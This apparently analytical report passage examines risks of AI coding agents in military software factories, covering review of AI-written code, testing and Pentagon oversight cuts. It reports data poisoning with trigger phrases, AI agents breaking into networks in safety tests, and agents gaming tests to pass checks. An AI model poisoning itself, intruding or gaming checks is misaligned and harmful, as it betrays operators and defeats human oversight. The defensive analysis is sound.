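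An attacker could also tamper with a coding model before a factory installs it. One method is data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training text so that the model later misbehaves when it encounters a certain trigger. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to affect models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Researchers had expected larger models to require more planted documents, so data poisoning may be easier than they had believed.

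The planted behavior in that study was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase. That is very different from a model that writes a subtle error into military software and otherwise works normally. The study also didn't cover models as large as today's leading ones. Still, coding models are trained on public repositories to which anyone can contribute, and a factory has no practical way to inspect the training data of a vendor's model. Freezing a model version, as the department advises, prevents later changes but doesn't remove poisoning that was already in the model.

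### What carries over to a military pipeline

There is no public case of an AI agent corrupting a military command system. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the military would probably classify such a case, and the software factory's staff might not notice it. The companies that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The table compares the conditions in the tests with those in a military software factory. The last two columns are inferences from the rules and arrangements the services have made public.

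| Condition | In the 2026 tests | In a military software factory | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a network | Write or repair software | Much lower |
| Access to the code | None, so an agent had to win over a maintainer | The factory gives the agent an account | Higher |
| Internet | Open, by choice or by mistake, except in the Hugging Face case | Absent on air-gapped networks, often present where teams write unclassified code | Lower on air-gapped networks |
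| Vendor's safeguards | Off | Depends on the contract and on who hosts the model | Lower if they are on |
| Reviewer | A volunteer who is wary of strangers | A colleague who expects changes from the agent | Higher |
| Signs of trouble | Odd traffic, new accounts, an unknown package | An ordinary merge request | Harder to notice |

The best reason not to apply the attack rates to a software factory is that the tasks differ. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and OpenAI's much lower rate on coding tasks fits that view. But some military teams do ask agents to carry out attacks. Carroll's proposal to have AI agents continuously probe authorized systems would recreate the conditions of the 2026 tests next to real command software.

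Vendor safeguards offer less protection here than in the hacking cases. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks may well stop an agent from publishing malware, but it is unlikely to stop one from translating "limited" as "available" in the aircraft-status service, because that looks like normal programming.

Air-gapped networks would have prevented most of what the agents did in July, because the agents could not have reached GitHub or PyPI. An air gap wouldn't necessarily contain an agent already inside the network. In December 2026 AISI reported on tests in a hardened network with no planted weaknesses. Each model started on one connected machine and had to take control of a protected research area. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber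 range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

AISI had turned the safeguards off, no human defenders were watching, and one important Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. AISI added that the test network was unusual because it ran entirely on local equipment, whereas most companies use cloud services. The military still has many closed networks of that kind, so this last caveat is less reassuring for it.

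Military factories also have staff that most open-source projects lack, including security assessors, a cybersecurity service provider and colleagues with clearances. They would probably notice an intruder sooner than a volunteer would. But the maintainer in AISI's incident had the advantage of reviewing a stranger's code, with no deadline and no reason to assume it was fine. A factory reviewer sees mostly good work from the same agent every day, while planners wait for the release.

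## Reviewing AI-written changes before they are merged

Peer review is often the last time a person reads a change line by line. Department-wide rules have covered peer review of AI-written code since September 8, 2026. They require human approval for some changes but do not clearly specify which ones.

### What the instruction requires

The Department of War's 37-page instruction on software has fewer than three pages of rules on AI, which start from the principle that AI-generated code is "unverified input". Programmers normally use "input" to mean data that a program receives from outside and should check before using. Teams must now treat AI-generated code with the same caution.

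| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Critical functions | A person reviews and approves AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality" | Which functions are critical |
| All AI-written code, including scripts and tests | The "same or similar" review and security testing as for hand-written code | Whether the reviewer of routine code has to be a person |
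| Accountability | Developers and their teams answer fully for code that an AI wrote or changed | How a vendor and a government approver share the blame |
| Records | Teams record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software | Which changes each model wrote |
| Tools | Teams use only approved AI tools, which must allow audits and keep government data out of outside models' training | How much of an agent's work an audit has to cover |
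| Training | "Appropriate" team members learn about common flaws in AI-written code | Who needs the training |
| Pipelines | The services authorize, monitor and protect pipelines as critical infrastructure | Whether every AI edit to a control gate needs human approval |

The "same or similar" rule is only as strict as the factory's rule for people. If a developer may merge a routine change without a second reader, the factory can accept an agent's routine change on the same terms.

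The rule on records also has a gap that weakens the rule on human approval. A factory has to record which models it used, but it doesn't have to mark the changes they wrote. Human approval is mandatory only for AI-generated changes, so somebody has to know that an AI wrote a change before the rule can apply. A developer who commits a chatbot's answer under her own name may bypass the rule without meaning to. GitLab, which sells software for hosting code and running pipelines, provides separate accounts for its own agents, but these don't identify AI-written text that a developer pastes in. A factory can avoid the problem by requiring human approval for every change to a critical function, including changes that people wrote.

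Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read the accountability rule as suggesting that staff could be "on the hook if things go badly", though the instruction sets no penalty. Accountability gives developers a reason to read the agent's work carefully, but it does not give them more time to do so.

Software developed with research or prototype funding is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use. An agent could therefore write much of a prototype under looser rules. If the prototype later became part of a command system, reviewers would have to check a large body of existing code instead of a series of small changes.

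### The word "critical"

The instruction's glossary defines neither "security-critical" nor "safety-critical". The services and agencies must set up a "risk-based review", and the instruction elsewhere tells them to delegate decisions to the "lowest practical level". The developer who directs the agent may therefore decide whether a change is critical, and she has an interest in deciding quickly.

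On a narrow reading, security-critical code enforces security through logins, encryption or access rules, and safety-critical code controls something physical, such as a weapon or an engine. An access rule in the integration layer would count, but a data mapping would not. The wording gives this reading some support, because the drafters used the broader term "mission-critical" for software development in the introduction to the AI rules but not in the sentence on human approval.

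On a broad reading, a function is critical if a fault in it could foreseeably cause serious harm. The runway mapping would count, because an error in it could lead planners to send a crew to a runway that is too short for its aircraft. GitLab's explanation of the rule is close to this reading, describing a safety-critical flaw as one "that can cost lives or platforms". GitLab sells tools that enforce such approvals, and its interpretation has no official standing. But the instruction itself requires attention to software safety "especially for operational technology and mission-critical systems". Operational technology controls physical equipment, and the instruction lists mission-critical systems separately, so the drafters evidently thought that other systems could raise safety questions too.

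| Change | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Login or encryption code | Critical | Critical |
| List of who may read aircraft-status messages | Critical | Critical |
| Conversion of runway lengths from feet to metres | Routine | Critical |
| Translation of the "limited" aircraft status | Routine | Critical |
| Test that checks the runway conversion | Routine | Probably critical |
| Rule that stops a release after a failed test | Unclear | Critical |
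| Wording of a notice on one screen | Routine | Routine |

An edit that tightens access rules should get the same human approval as one that loosens them, because the instruction covers changes to a critical function regardless of the kind of error they might introduce. Access rules can still cause disagreement because GitLab describes a security-critical flaw as one that lets an attacker in, and a rule that wrongly hides a squadron's aircraft from a commander would not do that.

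The broad reading suits a command system better, because these systems do most of their harm through wrong information. But it could cover too much, since almost any code in an air operations center could contribute to a death through a long enough chain of events. If every change is critical, the label no longer helps reviewers decide what to read first. A workable test is whether a change could put a wrong value into an order before a person checked the value against an independent source. The runway mapping would probably meet that test, but most display code would not.

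Several documents could show which reading a particular factory follows:

- guidance from the department or the service that defines the two terms
- the program's list of mission-critical functions and components, which a separate department instruction covers
- a safety analysis that names wrong airfield or aircraft data as a possible cause of accidents
- repository settings that show which folders need a named approver
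- any exception to the instruction that the service has obtained

Past merges are better evidence than any of these. An assessor can pick ten recent edits to data mappings and look up who approved each one and how soon after the developer or agent submitted it. This information does not appear to be public for Kessel Run's products.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (another name for merge requests) from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

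| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

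Output per developer grew by a factor of 2.09. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the extra work people took on was therefore approving changes without comment.

After the researchers adjusted for size and month, AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes. They also drew about 9 percent more human comments, but no more rounds of review. However, Zhong and colleagues found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The two studies differ on the form of the extra work, but both suggest that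 AI-written changes demand more from a reviewer who engages with them.

Careful review at the company had not returned to its earlier speed by 2026. Before output surged, nine in ten changes that got a written human comment went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered because fewer changes got careful review, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

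Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because these measures miss outages, poor maintainability and unnoticed faults. For the integration layer, unnoticed faults matter most, because nobody will revert a change that causes a wrong aircraft status until someone discovers the error.

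The size of the increase is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. A more cautious comparison of each developer with colleagues in the same month gives a gain of 1.46 times. The company had plenty of new code and no limit on its AI budget, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a factory like Kessel Run, which maintains old software alongside newer applications, review queues might therefore grow much faster for the newer code.

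### The arithmetic of a review queue

All the figures in this example are invented except the growth factor of 2.09. A team submits 40 changes a week, and a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each.

| Situation | Changes a week | Minutes per change | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| More changes, same care | About 84 | 30 | About 42 |
| More changes, no extra hours | About 84 | About 14 | 20 |
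| More changes, sorted by criticality | 17 critical and 67 routine | 30 for critical, 5 for routine | About 14 |

The 42 hours would be more than one person's working week. Sorting the changes saves about 28 of those hours, and the team then spends less time on review than it did before AI.

Suppose somebody labels the aircraft-status mapping as routine. The label saves 25 minutes because a reviewer spends only five minutes on the agent's edit, but the reviewer approves the translation of "limited" as "available". When maintenance crews discover the error, three planners spend six hours each rebuilding the day's missions, and two developers spend eight hours each tracing the fault and checking the other applications. Those 34 hours are more than the team saves in a week, and it takes about 82 correctly sorted routine changes to make up for them. The total leaves out what might happen if nobody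 found the error and an aircraft flew with a broken radar on a mission that needed one.

The team could define "critical" more cautiously without adding much review time. Including every shared mapping would double the critical group from 17 changes to 34 and raise review time from about 14 hours a week to about 21, which is half the time needed to read every change with full care. The main objection to the broader definition, that reviewers could not cope, is therefore weak as long as the team keeps the category within bounds.

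The example assumes that a 30-minute review would have caught the error, which is far from certain.

### How much human reviewers catch

There seems to be no good public measurement of the share of faults that human reviewers find in AI-written changes. Teams at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code, and that figure is sometimes useful as a sign that reviewers are paying attention. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said he liked rejection rate as a metric. He told the same conference that a team that accepted everything would end up with "some ugly code", GovCIO Media reported.

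Dahlgren's 70 percent rejection rate is hard to convert into a workload because it could refer to whole changes or to single suggestions in an editor. If teams reject 70 percent of whole changes, a team has to read about 133 changes a week to merge 40, which would take 67 hours at 30 minutes each. If they mostly reject single suggestions, each rejection may take a few seconds. The rate should also fall as models improve, so a drop could mean either that the code is better or that tired reviewers are rejecting less of it.

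Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than changes written by people. They also said they gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. But their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both kinds of change. The survey relied on self-reports and did not observe actual reviews.

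*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-authored changes in reasonably popular open-source projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI tools alone reviewed 59 percent and people alone reviewed 10 percent.

The researchers also found that, within the same projects, 71 percent of AI-authored changes received some kind of review, compared with 65 percent of human-authored changes. However, among reviewed changes, only 8 percent of the AI-authored ones were reviewed by people alone, compared with 25 percent of the human-authored ones. About 26 percent of human comments on AI-authored changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent of those on human-authored changes.

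These percentages don't carry over to a military software factory, which has stricter requirements than a volunteer project. It still matters whether a developer is steering an agent or reviewing its work. A developer who tells an agent five times to fix its tests leaves five comments in the record but may not have judged whether the result is right.

### AI reviewers of AI code

The instruction doesn't expressly require a human reviewer for routine changes, so using an AI reviewer is an obvious way to handle the volume of changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of such reviewers. It calls a factory "lights-off" when AI both writes and reviews the code.

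One test of AI reviewers used 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task contained a real bug that people later confirmed and fixed, but the AI reviewer was not told about it. The reviewer passed if the bug was among its five most serious findings. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7 percent five months earlier.

The best AI reviewer caught about 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the merge and 64 percent of those that people found only afterwards. The second result is a strong argument for using AI reviewers, since any human review before the merge had missed those bugs. It doesn't show that the AI is better than people overall, because the benchmark contains no bugs that humans never found.

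On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. AI reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere. The aircraft-status mapping is a problem of that kind. The edited line looks fine by itself, and a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing that nine applications read the status and what their users take "available" to mean.

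The AI reviewers seldom ran the code they were judging, and some relied on misleading descriptions of a change. In a software factory, the coding agent may write that description, so a confident but mistaken summary could mislead the reviewer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models rejected correct code and accepted faulty code. Their explanations did not always support their decisions, so it is risky for a human approver to read only the explanation.

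Using the same model to write and review code is also a problem because both copies can make the same mistake. If a model treats "limited" and "available" as near synonyms when it writes the mapping, a second copy will probably find the mapping reasonable because it has the same training. Starting a fresh session removes the memory of the first conversation but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

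Review by the same model can still be useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of their own code that had mathematically proven vulnerabilities. They flagged 70 of the 89, so they could recognize most of the flaws they had failed to avoid while writing. But the models were told what kind of problem to look for, and no standard security prompt would direct a model to check the meaning of an aircraft's status.

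Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

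The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. On the code modules, the same-model reviewer scored higher than the outside models. A cheaper outside model offered no advantage. The study is small, has one author, and includes some records that lack the raw output needed to verify them. It therefore supports trying a second strong model but not relying on one.

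Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so some of the agreement is due to chance, but the result is still a reason not to treat a second vendor's model as an independent check.

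A majority vote among AI reviewers can make shared errors harder to catch. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that if most reviewers make the same mistake, the vote overrules the one that got it right. The paper also cites research in which AI-written tests reflected the mistakes typical of AI-written code, while human mistakes varied much more. A coding agent's own test, a second agent's approval and a third agent's agreement may therefore be worth little more than one agent's opinion. A runway length from an official airfield chart is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any model's understanding of the code.

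AI reviewers are most useful for finding ordinary bugs before a person looks at the change. They may not make that person's review much better. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. The AI's comments drew the experts' attention to particular places. For a critical mapping, it is probably better for the human owner to form a view before reading the AI's findings.

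### Good practice and signs of rubber-stamping

Small changes are easier to review. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which bigger changes received a lower proportion of useful comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes were larger than others (a median of 66 lines against 41). A factory can tell its agents to put edits to shared mappings in separate merge requests. Otherwise, a tired reviewer may miss a one-line change of unit in the middle of 300 lines of display code. Changes can be split too far, though, because a reviewer who sees only fragments may not notice what they do together.

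Named owners for sensitive files help only if they have time to review changes. He and colleagues recommend that organizations plan review capacity along with output by setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. The owner of a mapping also needs a deputy. Without one, urgent changes will either wait until the owner returns from leave or go to somebody who doesn't know the data.

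The review is also better when the person who directed the agent doesn't approve its work. If she asked for limited aircraft to appear on the planners' list, she will check whether they appear. A colleague who starts from the code is more likely to ask what else the change does. He can write down how it alters the data before reading the agent's description, then compare the two.

| Possible sign of rubber-stamping | Where it shows | Innocent explanation |
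|---|---|---|
| Approvals without comment rise along with volume | Review history | The new changes are simpler |
| A large change gets approval within minutes | Time stamps | The reviewer had already read a draft |
| Reviewers almost never reject anything | Closed merge requests | The model has improved |
| Most human comments give the agent orders | Text of the comments | Colleagues discussed the substance elsewhere |
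| One person approves nearly all the agent's work | Approval records | Nobody else knows that code |
| The share of "critical" changes falls as volume grows | Labels on changes | The team is working mainly on displays |

An assessor who sees several of these signs should ask for the innocent explanations and check them against a few actual changes.

A factory can also measure its reviewers by planting errors. Each month, someone outside the team puts a fault, such as a changed unit, into a few merge requests, and the server blocks those requests from every release. The share of planted faults that reviewers find is a rough estimate of their catch rate for that kind of code. Yang and colleagues recommend building a similar test for AI reviewers from a team's own past bugs, which people could also take. If the owners of the mappings catch three planted faults out of ten, their approval satisfies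 the instruction but provides little protection. Reviewers should know about the exercise, though not which changes belong to it, because people who think their managers are trying to trick them tend to argue about the exercise instead of learning from it.

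## Testing, monitoring and stopping a release

Reviewers miss some faults however well a factory organizes their work. After the merge, a change still has to pass checks by the testers, the unit that receives the software and the people who monitor it in use.

Two faulty edits to the invented aircraft-status service help to compare these checks. In the first, the agent translates "limited" as "available", which gives wrong answers every day. In the second, an agent makes the service keep the report that arrived last instead of the one the base wrote last. These are normally the same report, but if a base loses its connection and later sends its stored reports, they can arrive out of order. The service then lists an aircraft that broke down at noon as "available" again because its morning report arrived after the noon one.

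The last two columns of the table are inferences.

| Check | Who does it | How often | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Contractor and government test teams | Automated tests on every change, larger tests at planned points | The translation fault, if a test contains the right answer | The ordering fault, unless a test includes a lost connection |
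| Independent cyber tests | Government testers from outside the program | "Periodic", with no set interval | A pipeline that an agent can change without approval | Both faults, because neither helps an attacker |
| Operational testing | The services' test agencies, with outside oversight of some programs | At planned events, with data from the pipeline in between | Either fault, if the trial includes an outage | Faults in later versions |
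| The receiving unit's acceptance | Staff at the center or aboard the ship | At each release, where the unit has a choice | The translation fault, if staff compare the result with their own records | Anything they don't try |
| Monitoring in use | The factory, the cybersecurity service provider and users | Continuously | Crashes, attacks and sudden jumps in the data | Wrong values that look normal |
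| Rollback | Operators or the factory | After somebody finds a fault | Nothing, because it only removes the faulty version | Data and orders that the version has already produced |

### Developmental tests and independent cyber tests

Developmental testing checks whether a team has built the software correctly. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) spreads it over the whole pipeline. Teams run unit tests during the build, then integration and mission-oriented tests before release. At delivery, they test the connections between systems again and run regression tests to check that older functions still work.

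The guidebook also calls for government testers to help define what counts as "done" in each development cycle and to help write testable criteria for fielding. This could be a strong safeguard against an agent's mistakes. For example, if a tester specified before the agent received its ticket that an aircraft with a broken radar must never appear as available, an edit that showed one as available would fail that criterion.

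Under the Department of War's 2026 instruction, teams document the faults that testers find, rank them in the list of pending work and track them until someone fixes them. The instruction doesn't require teams to fix a fault before release, so a known fault can still reach the field.

Rare faults are hard to find by random testing. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 1,000 situations and testers try 100 at random. The chance that every test passes is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. They would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. A tester could find the ordering fault in an afternoon by deliberately cutting and restoring the connection, but only if someone thinks to try it.

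The instruction also requires independent government testers to run periodic cyber tests, in which they confirm earlier findings, look for routes an attacker could take and judge how well the system would withstand an attack. These tests are the check most likely to reveal that a coding agent can edit its own control gates.

The instruction names pipelines and repositories in its rule on adversarial testing but not in its rule on independent government tests, so it is unclear whether the independent tests must cover them. A factory could read this as permission to have its own testers attack the pipeline and give the independent team access only to the running application. An assessor should therefore ask what the last independent test covered. US Cyber Command also stages simulated attacks on priority systems and passes its findings to the factories.

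### Operational testing and automated evidence

Operational testing checks whether the software helps its users do their job in realistic conditions. Traditionally, testers did this at a separate event near the end of a program. The instruction requires them to plan early, observe development and connect their evaluations to the pipeline. They must also accept automated test results, security scans, performance data and telemetry (data that a running system reports about itself) as evidence, if somebody has validated the data and it has "sufficient operational fidelity".

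The instruction gives no measure of fidelity, so testers have to judge it case by case. Suppose a factory replays 10,000 status messages that a base sent last month and compares the translations with maintenance records. This test provides good evidence about the translation fault, but none about the ordering fault if the connection never failed that month.

Accepting such evidence saves testers from repeating work and lets them examine far more versions than they could test by hand. But they may also miss the same problems the developers missed. To reduce this risk, the instruction lets both kinds of testers use the same data but evaluate it separately. This does more to keep their judgment independent than to fill gaps in the data, because an operational tester can reject a weak test but may not notice that nobody ran a necessary one.

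Timing also limits operational testing. The guidebook places it in the deploy phase, when the software may already be on its way to users. At a factory with several releases a day, the version tested in a two-week trial will also be out of date by the time the trial ends. The results are still useful for the parts that haven't changed, and the factory should be able to show which parts those are.

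### Whether testing can keep up

Schmidt and colleagues, two of whom used to head the Pentagon's operational test office, argue that software now reaches the field faster than anyone can objectively assess it. Assessment is difficult partly because each program depends on others that are also changing.

If each of the 12 applications that receive aircraft status could be running either of two versions, there are 4,096 possible combinations. If the applications share a fixed message format, testers can instead test each version against that format, which takes only 24 tests. However, these tests miss an edit that changes what a value means without changing the format, such as the translation of "limited".

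The paper's practical evidence consists of cases. In Project Overmatch, the Navy fielded a capability quickly by over-the-air update, but checking at scale that it worked with other systems proved complex and slow. The paper also reports that many rapid programs lack realistic test environments, and that program offices sometimes accept a greater risk of failure in operation to protect their budget or schedule. The argument is convincing about the direction of the problem, but the size of the problem is harder to judge because the paper gives no count of updates that failed in the field.

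Their remedies include automated tests on every change, a permanent network of simulators, AI tools that generate test cases, and more testers who understand both code and military operations. They want Congress to require programs to set aside time and money for operational tests, even if that delays fielding.

Simulation could help with rare faults, since a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, including hundreds with a broken connection. But someone has to build the simulator and prove that it resembles reality, which can take a long time. Developers of the simulator for testing the F-35 fighter in combat underestimated the work, abandoned the first design and started again. The manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft by the time the simulator was ready. A simulator for planning software should be easier to build because it needs much less physics, but it still has to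 represent tired planners, late reports and enemy interference with both.

Another proposal is to field updates first in a controlled "beta" that operators can quickly withdraw. For the status service, one center could use the new version while the others keep the old one. This would limit the harm from the translation fault, but it would reveal the ordering fault only if that center's connections failed during the trial.

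### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets the rules for operational testing and oversees the tests of selected programs. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over failed weapons, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. Its director reports to Congress and the defense secretary.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions",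 which he wrote affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. He put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge of the office and its reorganization, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

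The order also ended the office's contractor support. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO, objected that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

Some of the civilian posts have since been restored. The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The last row is the total for all the report's categories, including some not shown in the table.

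| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Staffing for cyber assessment had almost recovered by January, but air warfare still had fewer than half its posts. This gap matters for an air operations center because cyber staff are well placed to judge whether an intruder could get into the planning software, but judging whether the software's tanker plan makes sense takes experience of air operations.

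The number of programs the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO found had several causes. The number of programs per civilian post still rose from three before the cut to almost six after it, then fell to just under four by January.

Staff told GAO that they had been given more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. Because their office was cut, the staff have an incentive to emphasize the damage, but the figures support their account.

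Pentagon leaders argue that a smaller workforce forces testers to innovate. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this argument but answer that the necessary automation is still close to the prototype stage. Two of them ran the office and naturally value its work, but anyone who wants to replace testers with software still needs to show that the software exists.

The dispute was still open in the summer of 2026. In June the office was analyzing its own workforce and workload. In section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress had meanwhile required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter in which members of both armed services committees urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and complained that the department had never produced an analysis to justify them. According to the letter, civilian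 posts fell from 126 to 30. That starting point is higher than the one in GAO's table, probably because the two counts include different posts.

The letter also protested that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Outsiders could use those reports to see which programs had failed their tests and why, but without them an assessor has to get that information from the program itself.

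Even at full strength, DOT&E wouldn't have examined every release from a busy factory. It is useful because someone outside the program can look at a test plan and ask why no test cuts the connection. An assessor should find out whether the system is still on the oversight list.

### Project Gatekeeper

The Army is trying to close the gap between fielding and testing by automating more of the assessment. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that companies can submit code to the Army's DevSecOps platform and have it checked in near real time, even before the Army asks for bids. The code runs in isolated containers, away from operational data.

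For now, only companies whose staff have a Department of Defense identity card have access. The Army plans to open access to the public through Login.gov, the government's general sign-in service. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, hopes a company will be able to log in, submit code and get a "green check mark" within minutes.

The Army also plans to add frontier AI models, the most capable ones on the market, but hasn't named them. They are meant to strengthen the existing security tools, combine the findings into reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. If a model ranks a flaw near the bottom, people may never look at it.

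David Wright, the chief architect at the Army's Software and Innovation Center, said the aim was to make the process more accessible without lowering the security requirements. Early feedback should improve security, since a company can fix a weak component before it becomes part of a command system. But a fast, open test also makes it easier for an attacker to submit slightly different versions of the same code until one passes. A coding agent told only to pass the test could do the same. The Army could limit this by restricting the number of attempts and looking for code that changes only where a scanner flagged a problem.

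It is unclear whether a green check mark will replace an official's decision to accept the risk or only supply evidence for it. In either case, the check mark concerns security, so an error such as translating "limited" as "available" would probably pass.

### Independence when AI writes and tests

AI testers, like AI reviewers, can share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. When a test-writing agent reads the faulty mapping to find out what the service should do, it may record the fault as the expected result.

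The department already has a rule against a similar problem. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a manual that requires the government's test data for an AI system to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise, the model could do well because it had already seen the answers. The manual covers systems that contain AI, so the rule probably doesn't apply to the status service, which contains none even if an agent wrote every line. A factory could still apply the same principle by taking its expected results from maintenance records or airfield charts.

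A government team could also keep some tests, perhaps 50, outside the repository, where the agent can't read them, and report only whether the software passed. Coding agents sometimes break rules to pass a test, and an agent that can read a test can write code that does little more than pass it. Withholding tests conflicts with the guidebook, which treats open access to test data across all the teams as fundamental. Sharing test data among people is still sensible, but the teams' agents may also be able to read any repository that is open to every team.

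AI testers are still useful because they can produce unusual combinations to test faster than people can, and a model might well suggest testing for a lost connection when everybody else has forgotten to. Schmidt and colleagues recommend using AI this way while people keep control of the design and analysis. They also want the test tools to be tested as rigorously as the systems. Planted faults can measure how well reviewers find problems, and they would work for AI testers too.

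### Urgency and waivers

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that lists authorities to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may "waive non-statutory requirements" and escalate other problems for immediate resolution. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

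The memorandum also tells leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which could refer to agreement among offices or to whether an AI does what its makers intend.

The memorandum's goal is to have the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, but Courtney, a Navy officer, writes that authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three of the services he studied. He criticizes the board for dealing with blockages one at a time, after they arise, and would prefer a standing procedure by which one service accepts another's certification.

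The 30-day target matters for coding agents too. Code.mil advises teams to freeze the model version they have tested. A factory that switched to the newest model every month would have to repeat its evaluation each time or let an untested model edit the integration layer.

The extent of the board's power over ordinary command software is uncertain. The memorandum is about AI, so it clearly covers a coding agent or an AI planning aid. It is less clear whether it covers a change that an agent makes to the status service, because the resulting software contains no AI.

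The table separates requirements that rest on law from those the department made itself. The last column is an interpretation.

| Requirement | Basis | Can the department set it aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of operational testing for major acquisition programs | Title 10 of the US Code | No |
| The same oversight for other programs | The director or the defense secretary designates the program | Yes, by not designating it |
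| Authorization of a system before use | Federal information security law | No, but the department can shorten the procedure |
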